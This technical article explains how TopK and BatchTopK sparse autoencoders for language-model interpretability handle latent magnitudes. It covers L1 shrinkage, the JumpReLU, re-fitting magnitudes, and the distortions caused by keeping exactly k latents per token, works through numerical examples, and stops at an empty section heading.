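# How TopK and BatchTopK sparse autoencoders treat activation magnitudes

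## What the strength of a latent measures, and how a penalty distorts it

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to find out what the larger one represents. A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each layer it holds one vector of numbers per token, with 512 numbers in the small open model Pythia-70m and 768 in GPT-2 small. Single entries of this vector rarely mean anything on their own, because most respond to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that the model represents many more concepts than the vector has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction, which works because only a few concepts are present on any one token. To try to recover these concepts, a sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions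 and rewrites each token's vector as a sum of a few of them, each multiplied by a strength.

The first sparse autoencoders for language models kept the number of active directions small by penalising their strengths, which made the strengths too low. TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders drop the penalty and limit the number of active directions directly. TopK keeps the k highest-scoring directions on every token, while BatchTopK keeps an average of k per token over a batch. To tell whether the remaining strengths track anything in the model, we first need to know what a strength could track.

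### Encoder, decoder and scale

Write $x$ for the activation vector of one token. The encoder subtracts a learned offset $b$, multiplies by a matrix and adds a bias, which gives every latent a score. A latent is one unit of the autoencoder's hidden layer, and there can be a great many: Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder with 16 million of them on activations from GPT-4. In the baseline design a ReLU, the function that sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone, turns scores $s$ into magnitudes $z$:

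$$s = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad z = \text{ReLU}(s)$$

The latents with a magnitude above zero form the active set. The decoder multiplies each magnitude by that latent's direction $d_i$ and adds everything up to produce the reconstruction:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Many papers call latents "features". *A is for Absorption* (2024) uses "latent" for the unit and "feature" for a concept a human could recognise. That usage is better here because a latent's magnitude may not be the strength of a feature.

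Three numbers describe how well an autoencoder does. Reconstruction error is the squared distance $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$, which Gao and colleagues divide by the error of always predicting the average activation. L0 is the number of active latents on a token, usually averaged over many tokens. Downstream loss is the rise in the language model's prediction error when researchers replace $x$ with $\hat{x}$. Some papers convert downstream loss into a percentage, "loss recovered", where 0% is as bad as replacing the activation with zeros. Replacing it with zeros does so much damage that nearly any reconstruction scores well by comparison. Gao and colleagues' largest autoencoder recovers 98.2% by this measure, but GPT-4 with the autoencoder inserted predicts text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

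The decoder's sum does not fix the scale of a magnitude, because doubling $z_i$ and halving the length of $d_i$ gives the same reconstruction. So "this latent has magnitude 5" means nothing without the length of its direction. A penalty on magnitudes alone also fails, because training can make all of them tiny and the decoder directions correspondingly long. *Saturating Auto-Encoders* (2013) described this ambiguity for autoencoders trained on images and proposed holding every decoder direction at length 1, a remedy that later work on language models adopted. With length 1, a magnitude is the distance by which the latent moves the reconstruction along its direction. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes another fix, which is to leave the lengths free and penalise the product of magnitude and length.

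*Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (Lee, Davies and colleagues, 2025) points out that many published decoders do not have unit-length directions. Comparing magnitudes across latents therefore requires first dividing each direction by its length and multiplying the latent's magnitude by the same number. The scale of the inputs also matters. Gao and colleagues centre each activation vector and rescale it to length 1 before encoding, so a magnitude in their autoencoders is relative to the length of that token's centred vector. Equal magnitudes on two tokens can therefore correspond to contributions of different sizes to the model's original activations.

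### Shrinkage

Ideally one would train for low reconstruction error and low L0 together, but L0 changes in whole steps, so it provides no useful gradient. The standard substitute was the L1 penalty, which adds up the magnitudes on a token, multiplies the sum by a coefficient λ, and adds the result to the reconstruction error. Training can lower this penalty by switching latents off, as intended, but also by shrinking the magnitudes of the latents that stay on.

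One latent is enough to see the damage. Suppose the activation lies exactly along a unit-length direction with true strength $a$, and the latent's magnitude is $z$. The loss and its minimum are

$$L(z) = (a - z)^2 + \lambda z, \qquad -2(a - z) + \lambda = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; z = a - \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

With a true strength of 5 and λ = 2, the best magnitude is 4. A magnitude of 5 gives an error of 0 and a penalty of 10, while 4 gives an error of 1 and a penalty of 8, for a lower total of 9. The smaller magnitude doesn't increase sparsity, since the latent is active at both values. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) attributes the problem to the encoder having two jobs. It detects which latents are active, where a penalty is useful, and estimates how strong they are, where the penalty only adds bias.

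The penalty subtracts the same amount from every strength, stopping at zero. With λ = 2, a strength of 50 becomes 49, 2 becomes 1, and 0.8 becomes 0. This shrinkage changes the ratios between latents as well as the overall scale, so multiplying the whole reconstruction by a single number cannot undo it.

Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, worked out this case and then looked for the effect in autoencoders with 2,048 latents trained on Pythia-70m. The reconstructions averaged only 84% to 89% of the length of the inputs at five of the six layers, and above 99% at the last. This suggests shrinkage, but the length ratio can overstate it. Rajamanoharan and Conmy's team show that even an unbiased autoencoder returns vectors shorter than its inputs if it is imperfect, because whatever it fails to reconstruct is missing from the output. If it misses 20% of the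 squared length, its outputs are about 89% as long as the inputs (in root-mean-square terms), which is within Wright and Sharkey's range. The Gated paper therefore uses γ, defined so that dividing every reconstruction by γ minimizes the error. Without bias, γ is 1. For L1 autoencoders it was below 1 and fell further as the penalty grew, so the shrinkage is real.

When Wright and Sharkey retrained their decoders without the penalty, the correction each latent received correlated strongly with its frequency (0.79, on logged frequency) as well as with its strength. The one-latent formula implies that frequency should make no difference, but it leaves out the overlap between real latents.

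A more direct check is to freeze the active set and the decoder and re-fit only the magnitudes, which is called refinement. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, did this for an L1 autoencoder on synthetic data with known features. The magnitudes rose by 22.5% on average and the reconstruction error fell by 91%. These percentages come from one independent researcher's toy model, with 32 features in 8 dimensions, and won't transfer to a language model. The direction of the change does match the formula.

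Two methods for correcting this distortion appeared in early 2024. In February, Wright and Sharkey froze a trained encoder and learned one multiplier per latent, which cut reconstruction error by 6%. In April, the Gated autoencoder split the encoder into one part that determines which latents are active and another that estimates their magnitudes, and applied the penalty only to the first. In the same work, correcting only the magnitudes of an ordinary L1 autoencoder closed just a small part of the gap to the Gated one, which suggests that the penalty had also harmed the learned directions.

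### Subtracting from every value, or leaving survivors alone

With its two parts sharing most of their weights, the Gated encoder reduces to an ordinary encoder with a different activation function, the JumpReLU:

$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(s) = \begin{cases} s & \text{if } s > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The JumpReLU threshold θ is positive, and each latent may have its own. Rajamanoharan and Lieberum's team explain the JumpReLU's advantage with a latent whose score is high when its feature is present and low, but not always negative, when the feature is absent. If the scores on four tokens are 0.6, 0.9, 3 and 5, and only the last two tokens contain the feature, a plain ReLU leaves the latent active on all four. Lowering the encoder bias by 1 removes the two false activations, but it also reduces the true values to 2 and 4. A JumpReLU with θ = 1 removes the false activations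 and keeps the true values at 3 and 5. TopK also leaves the scores it selects unchanged.

The bias trick shrinks activations, as an L1 penalty does. *Saturating Auto-Encoders* had already observed that a ReLU with a bias acts as a "shrink" function for positive inputs, subtracting a constant and setting any negative result to zero. A JumpReLU sets values below its threshold θ to zero but subtracts nothing from the rest. Both functions lose a feature with a true strength of 0.8 if the threshold is higher, and a JumpReLU latent can never take a value between 0 and θ, so the JumpReLU improves only the features strong enough to clear the threshold.

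Leaving a score untouched is only as good as the score, though.

### Four things a faithful magnitude could mean

Papers that claim good magnitudes do not all mean the same thing. To distinguish their claims, we can use an example with two features whose unit-length directions $d_1$ and $d_2$ have a cosine similarity of 0.6, and a token whose activation (with the offset removed) is exactly $3d_1 + 2d_2$.

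A magnitude can be faithful in the sense that it is the best-fitting value for the chosen active set, so refinement would not change it. Suppose an input contains two features with strengths 3 and 2, whose unit directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6. If both latents are active, the best-fitting values are 3 and 2, the true strengths. If the selection rule admits only the first latent, its best-fitting value is 3 + 2 × 0.6 = 4.2, because it now also covers the part of the second feature that lies along its direction. Anyone can check whether a real model meets this standard without knowing the true features. The standard is also stricter than requiring no shrinkage. In Bal's toy model, refining a TopK autoencoder lowered the average magnitude by only 0.05% but cut reconstruction error by 65%, because individual values were off in both directions and the errors cancelled in the mean.

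Lee and colleagues look instead at the magnitudes as a group. If the decoder directions have unit length and are nearly perpendicular, the length of the whole list of magnitudes should roughly equal the length of the input. Their argument expands $\|x\|^2$ into the sum of squared magnitudes plus a cross term for each pair of latents, and bounds the cross terms. With $h$ latents and a largest cosine of ε between any two directions,

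$$\frac{\|x\|^2}{1 + \varepsilon(h-1)} \;\le\; \|z\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{\|x\|^2}{1 - \varepsilon(h-1)}$$

The bound assumes the worst case and gives no useful limit for real dictionaries. With 10,000 latents, the upper limit exists only if ε is below about 0.0001. Lee and colleagues found that trained decoders often exceed a far looser theoretical value, which is about 0.49 for 10,000 latents in 768 dimensions. This leaves only a rule of thumb, which can fail even on a perfect decomposition. In the two-feature example, the correct magnitudes, 3 and 2, have a combined length of 3.6, while the input has a length of 4.5, so by this test the correct magnitudes are too small.

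An autoencoder can also achieve good downstream loss without matching the input's size. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders to preserve the language model's final predictions, not to reconstruct the activation. At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, the reconstructions averaged 31% of the input's length (leaving out the first token of each text), against 92% for an ordinary autoencoder, and both raised the model's prediction loss by about 0.145. GPT-2 rescales its activations before using them (layer normalisation), so a vector that is too short but points the right way can have much the same effect.

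For interpretability, the most important sense is probably that a magnitude should reflect one feature and not a mixture. The 4.2 above is the best fit but fails in this sense, because the feature's strength is 3 and the rest comes from something else. Mixing can also lower a value. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* demonstrates "partial absorption", in which a latent fires weakly on its own feature because the latent for another feature that tends to occur with it already represents part of it. *Feature Hedging* (2025) attributes another kind of mixing to autoencoders with too few latents, which blend correlated features into the same latent.

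Very different decompositions can reconstruct the same activation equally well, so reconstruction error cannot distinguish between them. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a case in which the activations vary mostly along one dominant direction. One latent aligned with that direction can reconstruct the component exactly, and so can several partly aligned latents whose sideways parts cancel. Suppose the component has strength 5. A single aligned latent needs a magnitude of 5, while two latents tilted 60° to either side need 5 each, since each contributes only half its magnitude along the dominant direction. TopK training does not favor either solution if k is large enough to allow both. An L1 penalty favors the single latent, because its total magnitude is 5 rather than 10. When the paper's experiments added such a penalty back to TopK training, separately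 trained autoencoders agreed more on their most important latents. So the penalty makes magnitudes too low, but it also provides some useful pressure towards simple explanations, and removing it removes both effects.

Finally, a magnitude might count as faithful only if it persists when the input changes in ways that shouldn't matter. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, test this with paraphrases. They define a latent's sensitivity as the probability that a latent active on a text is also active on a paraphrase of it. As Huang and colleagues acknowledge, some latents legitimately respond to particular words, and a low score is not a defect in those. The measure also records only whether a latent is active, so a drop in magnitude from 5 to 0.5 under rewording doesn't lower the score.

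## 2013 to June 2024: keeping the k largest scores instead of penalising size

The method that replaced the L1 penalty in language-model autoencoders is older than those autoencoders. In *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, circulated since December 2013, Makhzani and Frey (2014) kept only the k largest scores on each input and trained the network on reconstruction error alone. They worked with small images and wanted features that would help a classifier. They did not examine whether the kept values were accurate, although the algorithm they started from does compute accurate values.

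### The k-sparse autoencoder

Their encoder reuses the decoder's directions, so a latent's score is the inner product of its own direction with the input, plus a bias. One training step goes as follows:

1. Compute the scores of all latents, $s = W^\top x + b$, where the columns of $W$ are the decoder directions.
2. Keep the k largest scores and set all others to zero.
3. Multiply each surviving score by its direction, add up the results (plus an offset) and measure the squared distance to the input.
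4. Change the weights by gradient descent, passing the gradient only through the k survivors.

The network has no ReLU. Its only nonlinear operation is selecting the k largest scores, which it keeps unchanged. With an L1 penalty of λ = 2, the best magnitude for a feature of strength 5 was 4. Without the penalty, λ is 0 and the same calculation gives 5.

On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Makhzani and Frey trained an autoencoder with 1,000 latents and then fitted a simple classifier to its features. With k = 25, the classifier got 1.35% of digits wrong, compared with 7.20% for one trained on raw pixels and 1.95% for one trained on features from a denoising autoencoder. With k = 10, the error rose to 2.10%. The best result came from training with k = 25 but keeping 75 latents when extracting features (see the next section).

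Because of step 4, a latent that never makes the top k receives no gradient to improve its chances, so it can stay dead for the rest of training. Makhzani and Frey dealt with this by starting with a large k, for example 100, and lowering it to 15 over the first half of training.

### GPT-2 small and GPT-4

In June 2024 Gao and colleagues applied the rule to language models. They took activations from the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of the model reads and adds to, at layer 8 of GPT-2 small and about five sixths of the way through GPT-4. Their encoder has weights of its own, which start out as a copy of the decoder's and then drift apart:

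$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2$$

Their code also applies a ReLU so that no magnitude is negative, but this made no visible difference to training, because the k largest of many thousands of scores are almost always positive. The practical attraction of TopK was that researchers could set L0 directly by choosing k, whereas with an L1 penalty they have to try several values of λ to get the L0 they want.

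Dead latents were a much bigger problem at this scale, making up 90% of the dictionary in some runs without countermeasures. The team added a second loss term that trains latents that have not activated for about 10 million tokens to reconstruct whatever the active ones missed. In the 16-million-latent autoencoder, only 7% ended up dead. Because the second term applies only to inactive latents, reconstruction error remains the only pressure on the magnitudes of active ones.

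With 32,768 latents, TopK reconstructed activations better than a ReLU autoencoder at the same L0 and about as well as the Gated design. Its advantage over ReLU grew with dictionary size. At the same reconstruction error, TopK also degraded the language model's predictions less than ReLU. These results don't show that TopK's magnitudes are right, because a better dictionary or a better choice of latents would produce the same advantage.

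### A cutoff that moves with the input

Write $\tau(x)$ for the k-th largest score on a token. The TopK rule is then

$$z_i = \begin{cases} s_i & \text{if } s_i \ge \tau(x) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Ties aside, TopK keeps a latent when its score is at least the k-th largest on that token. As Gao and colleagues note, this is a JumpReLU whose threshold the encoder recomputes for every token. Suppose k = 2 and the three highest scores on one token are 6, 5 and 4.9. The cutoff is 5, so the latent with 4.9 is set to zero. On another token the highest scores are 1.2, 0.7 and 0.1, so the cutoff is 0.7 and the latent at 0.7 keeps its full value. Whether a latent is active therefore depends on the other latents' scores as well as its own, but the value of an active latent depends only on its own score.

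Gao and colleagues rank the raw scores and reset every decoder direction to length 1 after each training step. The reset is optional, because without a size penalty, shrinking magnitudes while lengthening directions doesn't lower the loss, but they found that it reduces the error slightly. It also makes a latent's score equal to the distance the latent would move the reconstruction.

If the lengths are free, the two come apart. A latent with score 4 and a direction of length 0.5 moves the reconstruction by 2, while one with score 3 and length 1 moves it by 3, yet the raw ranking puts the first ahead. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, a set of 256 autoencoders covering every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, leave the lengths free during training and rank the product of score and length instead. They do this to avoid a correction to the gradient that fixed lengths require and that they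 suspect of adding noise. After training they rescale every direction to length 1 and multiply the encoder's weights and biases by the old length, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged and turns the product into the magnitude. (They also swap the per-token cutoff for a fixed threshold.)

Even with unit-length directions, a score depends on the length of the input as well as the match in direction, because it is an inner product. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) criticises this and replaces the score with a learned blend of cosine similarity and input length. The criticism has little force for selection in TopK without an encoder bias, because a longer input multiplies every score on the token by the same factor and doesn't change their ranking. It matters when tokens compete with each other for latents, as in BatchTopK.

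Neither ranking accounts for overlap between latents. If two latents have nearly the same direction, both score highly whenever either is needed, and TopK may keep both even though the second adds almost nothing to the reconstruction.

### The best magnitudes for a fixed active set

Overlap affects the values too. Take the active set $A$ as given and let $D_A$ be the matrix whose columns are the directions of the latents in it. The magnitudes that minimise $\|x - b - D_A z\|^2$ are

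$$z_A^* = (D_A^\top D_A)^{-1} D_A^\top (x - b)$$

provided that no direction in the set is a combination of the others. The factor on the right, $D_A^\top (x-b)$, takes the inner product of the input with each active direction. The inverse matrix then removes what the directions share.

In the earlier example of two features with strengths 3 and 2 and a cosine similarity of 0.6, the inner products are 3 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.2 and 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.8. The correction turns them back into 3 and 2. An encoder that stops at the inner products, as the 2013 encoder does before its dictionary has adapted, would return 4.2 and 3.8, and its reconstruction would have a length of 7.2, compared with 4.5 for the input. Large errors can therefore occur without any penalty, and in this case the encoder overestimates both strengths.

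Makhzani and Frey set out to approximate an algorithm called iterative thresholding with inversion. It estimates the active set from the k largest inner products, applies the formula above to that set, uses the unexplained remainder to improve the estimate, and repeats. Inverting a matrix for every image took too much computation, so their network estimates the active set once and uses the scores unchanged as activations. Gradient descent gradually moves the weights towards values for which the scores are close to those the formula gives.

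They also proved a condition under which the first guess is already the right set:

$$k\mu \le \frac{z_k}{2 z_1}$$

Here μ is the largest cosine, in absolute value, between any two directions, and $z_1$ and $z_k$ are the largest and smallest true strengths. The theorem gives no assurance at the scale of language models. Any 32,768 directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small must include a pair with a cosine of at least 0.036 in absolute value (by the Welch bound), so the condition fails for every k from 15 upwards, even if all the strengths are equal. TopK may still choose the right latents, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The theorem also covers only the choice of latents, not their values.

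Giving the encoder its own weights helps. In the two-feature example, the vector $w_1 = (d_1 - 0.6\,d_2)/0.64$ has an inner product of exactly 1 with $d_1$ and 0 with $d_2$, so it recovers the strength 3 and ignores the second feature. But the correction in the formula depends on which other latents are active, while $w_1$ is the same on every token. To be exact whichever other latents are active, $w_1$ would have to be perpendicular to every other direction in the dictionary. Thousands of directions will normally span all 768 dimensions, and the only vector perpendicular to all of them is zero, which cannot have an inner product of 1 with $d_1$.

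O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that an encoder consisting of one linear map and a nonlinearity cannot recover every feature's strength exactly, even when a slower method could. They assume that there are more features than dimensions and that at most K features are active at once, with K at least 2. The difference between the encoder's output and the best sparse code is the "amortisation gap". It arises from replacing a separate optimisation for each input with one quick learned function. The theorem considers every possible combination of K features, though, and real text presumably uses a small part of them. The gap therefore exists in principle, but experiments are needed to measure its size in a language model.

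### Re-fitting the magnitudes

Gao and colleagues passed activations through a trained autoencoder and recorded which latents were active. They then froze that set and the decoder, and adjusted only the nonzero magnitudes until the reconstruction error stopped falling. They used projected gradient descent, which takes an ordinary downhill step, sets any negative value to zero, and repeats. Ruling out negative values keeps the comparison fair, because the encoder cannot produce them either. Inference-time optimisation, an earlier procedure, can also change which latents are active.

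They compared ReLU autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty against TopK autoencoders, and reported the results as plots:

- The re-fitted magnitudes were higher on average for ReLU, as shrinkage predicts. For TopK they moved up and down without a preferred direction, and they moved less.
- Reconstruction error fell noticeably for both.
- Downstream loss also fell for both, so the corrections mattered to the language model and did not just polish the fit.
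- Refinement closed only part of the gap between ReLU and TopK.

The refined ReLU autoencoder did not catch up with TopK, so shrinkage is not the only problem with the L1 penalty. The rest of the difference must come from the directions or the choice of latents, which agrees with the results of the Gated experiments two months earlier.

The toy-model percentages from Bal in the previous section come from a rerun of this test in July 2026. Each of the 32 synthetic features is zero 95% of the time and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The features differ in importance, and the network drops the 10 least important ones and represents the other 22. Bal trained autoencoders with 128 latents on the 8-dimensional activations and picked two with nearly the same L0, one with an L1 penalty (λ = 0.1) and one with TopK (k = 4). Refinement on 5,000 held-out activations gave these results:

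| Autoencoder | L0 | Fall in reconstruction error | Change in average magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 4.23 | 91.2% | +22.5% |
| TopK | 4.00 | 64.8% | −0.05% |

The shifts go in the same direction as in the 2024 result. The improvements are probably this large because the toy space is so small, which gives refinement a lot of room. Four directions with freely adjustable magnitudes, positive or negative, can capture half the squared length of a random vector in 8 dimensions before any learning, whereas 32 directions in 768 dimensions capture about 4%. Four active latents are also more than most inputs need, since on average only 1.6 of the 32 features are active, so the encoder has to find values for the surplus latents.

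Before refinement, the average errors over three training runs were 0.0143 for L1 and 0.0106 for TopK. If the percentages in the table apply to these averages, refinement reduces the errors to about 0.0013 for L1 and 0.0037 for TopK. L1 then has the lower error, which is the opposite of what Gao's team found. The TopK dictionary was still better, because it contained a close match for all 22 represented features in every run, while the L1 dictionary matched 77% on average. Refined reconstruction error is evidently a poor guide to which dictionary better matches the features, at least in 8 dimensions.

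### No average bias, and wrong values all the same

It is easy to read "TopK has no shrinkage" as "TopK magnitudes are correct". The training condition shows how much weaker the first statement is. Suppose training has settled, so that scaling one latent's encoder weights slightly up or down no longer changes the loss. Leaving aside changes in the active set, which the gradient ignores as well, this gives

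$$\mathbb{E}\big[z_i \, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x})\big] = 0 \;\text{ for TopK}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[z_i \, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x})\big] = \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[z_i] \;\text{ for L1}$$

The term $d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x})$ is the amount of the input left over along the latent's direction, which is how much the latent's magnitude should increase if the other latents stay fixed. Its magnitude-weighted average is λ/2 for an L1 autoencoder, matching the shortfall in the one-latent calculation, and zero for TopK.

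But this is an average over all the tokens on which the latent is active, perhaps millions. A latent whose best values on two tokens are 2 and 4, and which returns 3 on both, has no average bias but is wrong by 1 each time. The least-squares solution requires the leftover to be zero for every active latent on every token. That is why refinement can remove most of the error without changing TopK's average magnitude.

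Imperfect optimisation can't fully explain the remaining TopK error. Bal attributes the error to it because the magnitudes came from one training run and not an exact solution. But *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) states that the gap closes only if the encoder is both well enough trained and expressive enough, and a single linear read is not expressive enough in general. More training would reduce the error from imperfect optimisation but not the error from the encoder's limited expressiveness. No experiment discussed here separates the two for a language model.

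There is some evidence that re-fitted magnitudes behave differently inside a language model. In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) re-fitted magnitudes by least squares with a positivity constraint, using only latents that the encoder had already activated. They used Llama Scope, whose autoencoders He's team trained with TopK, and Gemma Scope, a comparable set for Google's Gemma 2 models. They tested pairs of sentences in which one calls for "is" and the other for "are". They took the difference in a fixed group of latents between the two sentences, decoded it into a vector, added that vector to the model's activations on one sentence, and checked whether the model now preferred the other sentence's verb.

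On 304 new inputs to Llama-3.1-8B, the encoder's own magnitudes switched the verb 175 times. With the re-fitted magnitudes, and the added vector rescaled to the same total length, 11 of those switches disappeared and one new one appeared. When the researchers instead rescaled the vector to disturb the model's whole output distribution by the same amount, all 304 decisions matched. So for this task, most of the difference was in one overall strength per input. Two sets of magnitudes on the same active latents can still lead to different conclusions in a few cases, even when both fit the activation at least as well as the encoder does. The result doesn't show which magnitudes were better, and Zhang and colleagues stress that agreeing with the encoder doesn't prove magnitudes right.

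### Why a short reconstruction does not prove shrinkage

The length ratio that *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* used as its proxy for shrinkage takes less computation than refinement, but it is also below 1 for an unbiased autoencoder whose reconstructions are imperfect.

To see how far below, subtract the average activation from the inputs, so that $x$ has mean zero. If the reconstruction is a best fit, what it misses is perpendicular to it, on average for a trained encoder without bias and on every token after refinement. Pythagoras' theorem then gives

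$$\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|\hat{x}\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}\|\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2}} = \sqrt{1 - u}$$

where $u$ is the share of the variance that the autoencoder leaves unexplained. With 10% unexplained the ratio is √0.9, or about 0.95, and with 30% it is 0.84. Centring matters here. If the average activation accounts for half of the squared length of the raw inputs, the offset $b$ restores that half for free, and the same 10% of unexplained variance gives a ratio of about 0.97.

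A latent's magnitude can be too large even when the reconstruction is shorter than the input. In the two-feature example with k = 1, the best-fitting magnitude for the one latent kept is 4.2, but the feature's strength is 3. The reconstruction is still only 0.93 times as long as the input. Someone who compared only the lengths would see shrinkage and raise the magnitude, which is already 40% higher than the feature's strength.

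The length becomes informative in combination with the error. The bias measure γ that Rajamanoharan and colleagues defined in the Gated paper can be written with $m$ for the ratio of squared lengths:

$$\gamma = \frac{2m}{m + 1 - u}$$

With 10% of the variance unexplained and a length ratio of 0.95, $m$ is 0.9 and γ is 1, so there is no bias. If the length ratio is 0.85 instead, γ is about 0.89, and the reconstructions are too small. Stretching an unbiased reconstruction to the length of its input increases the error, from 10% to 10.3% in the first case.

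## What the same count on every token does to weak and strong latents

Refinement corrects the magnitudes of the latents TopK keeps, but it cannot restore the ones TopK removes. TopK keeps k latents for every token, whether the token's activation needs one latent or five.

### Two tokens and three slots

Suppose k = 3 and every decoder direction has length 1. The table lists the five highest scores on a simple token and on a complex one.

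| Token | Scores | TopK keeps | TopK cuts | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 9, 1.2, 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 | 9, 1.2, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Complex | 8, 7, 6, 5, 4.5 | 8, 7, 6 | 5, 4.5 | 6 |

TopK keeps a latent with a score of 0.9 on the simple token and cuts one with a score of 5 on the complex token. If the directions are perpendicular and the scores are the true strengths, each latent contributes its score squared to the token's squared length. Keeping three latents per token then leaves out 0.4% of the simple token's squared length of 83.6 and 23% of the complex token's 194.25. The second and third latents on the simple token reduce the squared error by 2.25, while a fourth and fifth on the complex token would have reduced it by 45.25, about 20 times as much.

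The cutoff also makes it harder to compare one latent across tokens. Suppose the 0.9 on the simple token and the 5 on the complex token belong to the same latent. TopK keeps the 0.9 and sets the 5 to zero, so ranking the two tokens by this latent's magnitude reverses the order of the encoder's scores. A zero from TopK usually means that k other latents scored higher on that token, so the feature may still have been strong there.

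### Where the weak survivors come from

The 1.2 and 0.9 on the simple token may be real, weak features, or they may come from overlap with the strong one. If a latent's direction has a cosine of 0.1 with the direction of the latent at 9, its inner product with the activation is 0.9 even when its own feature is absent. The best-fitting magnitudes are then 9 and 0, and keeping the 0.9 adds 0.81 to the squared error.

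Overlap of this size can easily arise by chance. Two random directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small typically have a cosine of about ±0.036, so among 32,768 random directions, about 90 would have a cosine above 0.1 with any given one. Trained directions aren't random, and an encoder with its own weights can cancel part of the overlap. But TopK keeps the three highest scores however small they are, and on a simple token the second and third are small enough for overlap to matter.

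TopK produces fewer spurious weak activations than ReLU. Gao and colleagues tested this with automatically generated explanations. For each latent, they turned up to 16 random activations into short token patterns and checked what share of another 16 activations the patterns predicted. With the same dictionary size and a similar L0, that share was more than 1.5 times as high for TopK as for ReLU. The patterns' precision, which is the share of predicted activations that occur, was less than 10% lower. Gao and colleagues attribute the improvement to TopK setting small activations to zero. TopK does that on crowded tokens, where the cutoff is high, but it keeps small values on simple tokens. The comparison averages over all tokens, so TopK might do worse in a test on simple tokens alone.

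Ranking has a clear advantage over a threshold when a token's whole activation is small. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) gives a two-dimensional example with six clusters of points, each standing for a concept. The clusters lie 60° apart as seen from the origin, at distances that alternate between 1 and 3. A latent that points at a near cluster scores 1 on that cluster and 3 × cos 60° = 1.5 on each neighbouring far cluster, so no threshold can switch it on for its own cluster and off for the neighbours. TopK with k = 1 would pick the right latent every time, because the latent's score of 1 on its own cluster is higher than the 0.5 of its neighbours' latents, and its 1.5 on a neighbouring cluster is lower than the 3 of that cluster's latent.

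The trained autoencoders only partly matched this prediction. Hindupur's team used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, to measure how well single latents picked out a concept. ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached 1 for a far cluster but never exceeded 0.5 for a near one. TopK latents scored about the same on both, but not very high on either. The smallest k tested was 4, which is large for two-dimensional data, so the experiment did not include the setting in which ranking should work best.

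### What a cut latent does to the ones that stay

Cutting a latent also changes the best magnitudes for the latents that are kept. Suppose two unit directions have a cosine of 0.3, and their strengths in an activation (offset removed) are 10 and 4. With only one slot, the best-fitting magnitude for the first latent is 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 11.2, which is too high for the same reason as the 4.2 in the earlier example. If the cosine is −0.3, the best magnitude is 10 − 1.2 = 8.8, which is too low. With two slots, refinement returns exactly 10 and 4 in both cases.

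For the general case, let $A$ be the set of kept latents and $O$ the set of omitted ones, with directions $D_A$ and $D_O$ and true strengths $a_A$ and $a_O$. If the activation is exactly the sum of these features, then substituting $x - b = D_A a_A + D_O a_O$ into the least-squares formula from the previous section gives

$$z_A^* = a_A + (D_A^\top D_A)^{-1} D_A^\top D_O\, a_O$$

This is an ordinary least squares regression of the activation on the kept directions. The second term is omitted-variable bias, which is zero only when the sum of the omitted features is perpendicular to every kept direction.

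Training on reconstruction error favours the distorted value. At a cosine of 0.3, the true strength of 10 leaves a squared error of 16, while the distorted strength of 11.2 leaves 14.56.

The shifts are larger when TopK cuts larger activations. With random directions in 768 dimensions, cutting 5 and 4.5 from the complex token shifts each survivor by about 0.24 up or down, which is small next to magnitudes of 6 to 8. On the simple token, where TopK cuts 0.5 and 0.3, the shift is about 0.02. Features that occur together may have related directions, though, which would make the cosines and the shifts larger. If the omitted 5 has a cosine of 0.3 with one survivor and is perpendicular to the rest, it shifts that survivor by 1.5.

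A trained encoder computes every score before TopK selects latents, so it cannot adjust a score for the latents that TopK will cut. Suppose the pair with strengths 10 and 4 and cosine 0.3 occurs on many tokens. On half of them, both latents get a slot. On the other half, stronger latents with unrelated directions fill the other slots, and TopK cuts the second latent. The best magnitude for the first latent is 10 when both are kept and 11.2 when the second is cut, but its score is the same on all these tokens. The score that minimises the total error is about 10.6, which is too high on the first half and too low on the second.

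Refinement would lower the 10.6 on half of the tokens and raise it on the other half, with almost no change on average. Gao and colleagues found this pattern when they refined TopK magnitudes. Cutting latents is one possible source of the errors that remain without shrinkage, although the experiment didn't separate it from other possible sources.

### Exactly k, or at most k

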